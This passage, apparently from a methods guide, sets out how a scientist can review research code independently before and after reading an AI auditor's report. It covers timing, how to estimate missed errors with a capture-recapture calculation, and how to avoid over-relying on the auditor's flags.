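| 2. Check those files without the report | 60 minutes | Mixed evidence on accepting wrong advice; extrapolated for finding unflagged errors |
| 3. Read the report and decide on each flag | 50 minutes | Tested on fact-checkers for showing evidence before verdicts; otherwise extrapolated |
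| 4. Compare the two sets of findings | 10 minutes | Extrapolated |
| 5. Search the unflagged parts | 50 minutes | Good evidence of the danger; extrapolated as a remedy |

The scientist starts by choosing files where an error could overturn the main claim. In this project, these might be the script that separates the training years from the test years and the one that calculates the forecasting error. They add two more files at random, because an auditor may do better on the obviously important files than on the rest. Before the report can influence them, they also write down the questions they will use in step 5, such as "Did both models receive the same rainfall data?"

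During the first pass, the scientist records each suspected problem and its location, along with anything they checked and found sound. A written record makes it harder to forget a suspicion when the report doesn't mention it. If the report contradicts one of their findings, they should go back to the code before changing their mind.

They then open the report and start with the flags that would change the paper's conclusion, since 50 minutes may not be enough for all of them. For each flag, they read the quoted code or data before the auditor's verdict, if the format allows it, and write one line of evidence for their decision to accept or reject the flag.

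Comparing the two sets of findings gives a rough estimate of how many problems both reviews missed. Suppose the scientist found four real problems in the chosen files, and the report lists nine real problems in those files, including three of the scientist's four. The auditor therefore caught three-quarters of the problems that the scientist found independently. If it caught the same share of all the problems, the files contain about 12 (9 ÷ 0.75). The two reviews found ten different problems between them, so they missed about two.

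Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. It works only if the two searches are independent, which is a good reason to do the first one without the report. The estimate is also very imprecise with such small numbers, since three out of four is compatible with an auditor that catches anywhere from about 20% to 99% of problems. If people and language models tend to notice the same easy errors, the true number remaining will be higher than the estimate. A research group could get a more useful figure by pooling results from many projects.

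The last 50 minutes go to files with no flags and to flagged files where the auditor commented on something else. The scientist should set this time aside before opening the report, because a long list of flags can use it up. The mammography experiments give good reason to expect that people will otherwise miss more in the material the auditor did not flag. Telling the scientist to look carefully is unlikely to be enough, since telling Skitka's students to verify everything did not measurably help.

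The scientist therefore works through the questions from step 1 and writes down the lines of code that answer each one. For the rainfall question, they might find that the new model received measurements from the day of the flood, while the old one received only the previous day's forecast. That comparison would be unfair, but the auditor might have had nothing to flag because each script could run correctly and match its description. After finding an error like this, the scientist should check the project's other comparisons for the same fault before trusting them just because the report raises no problems with them.
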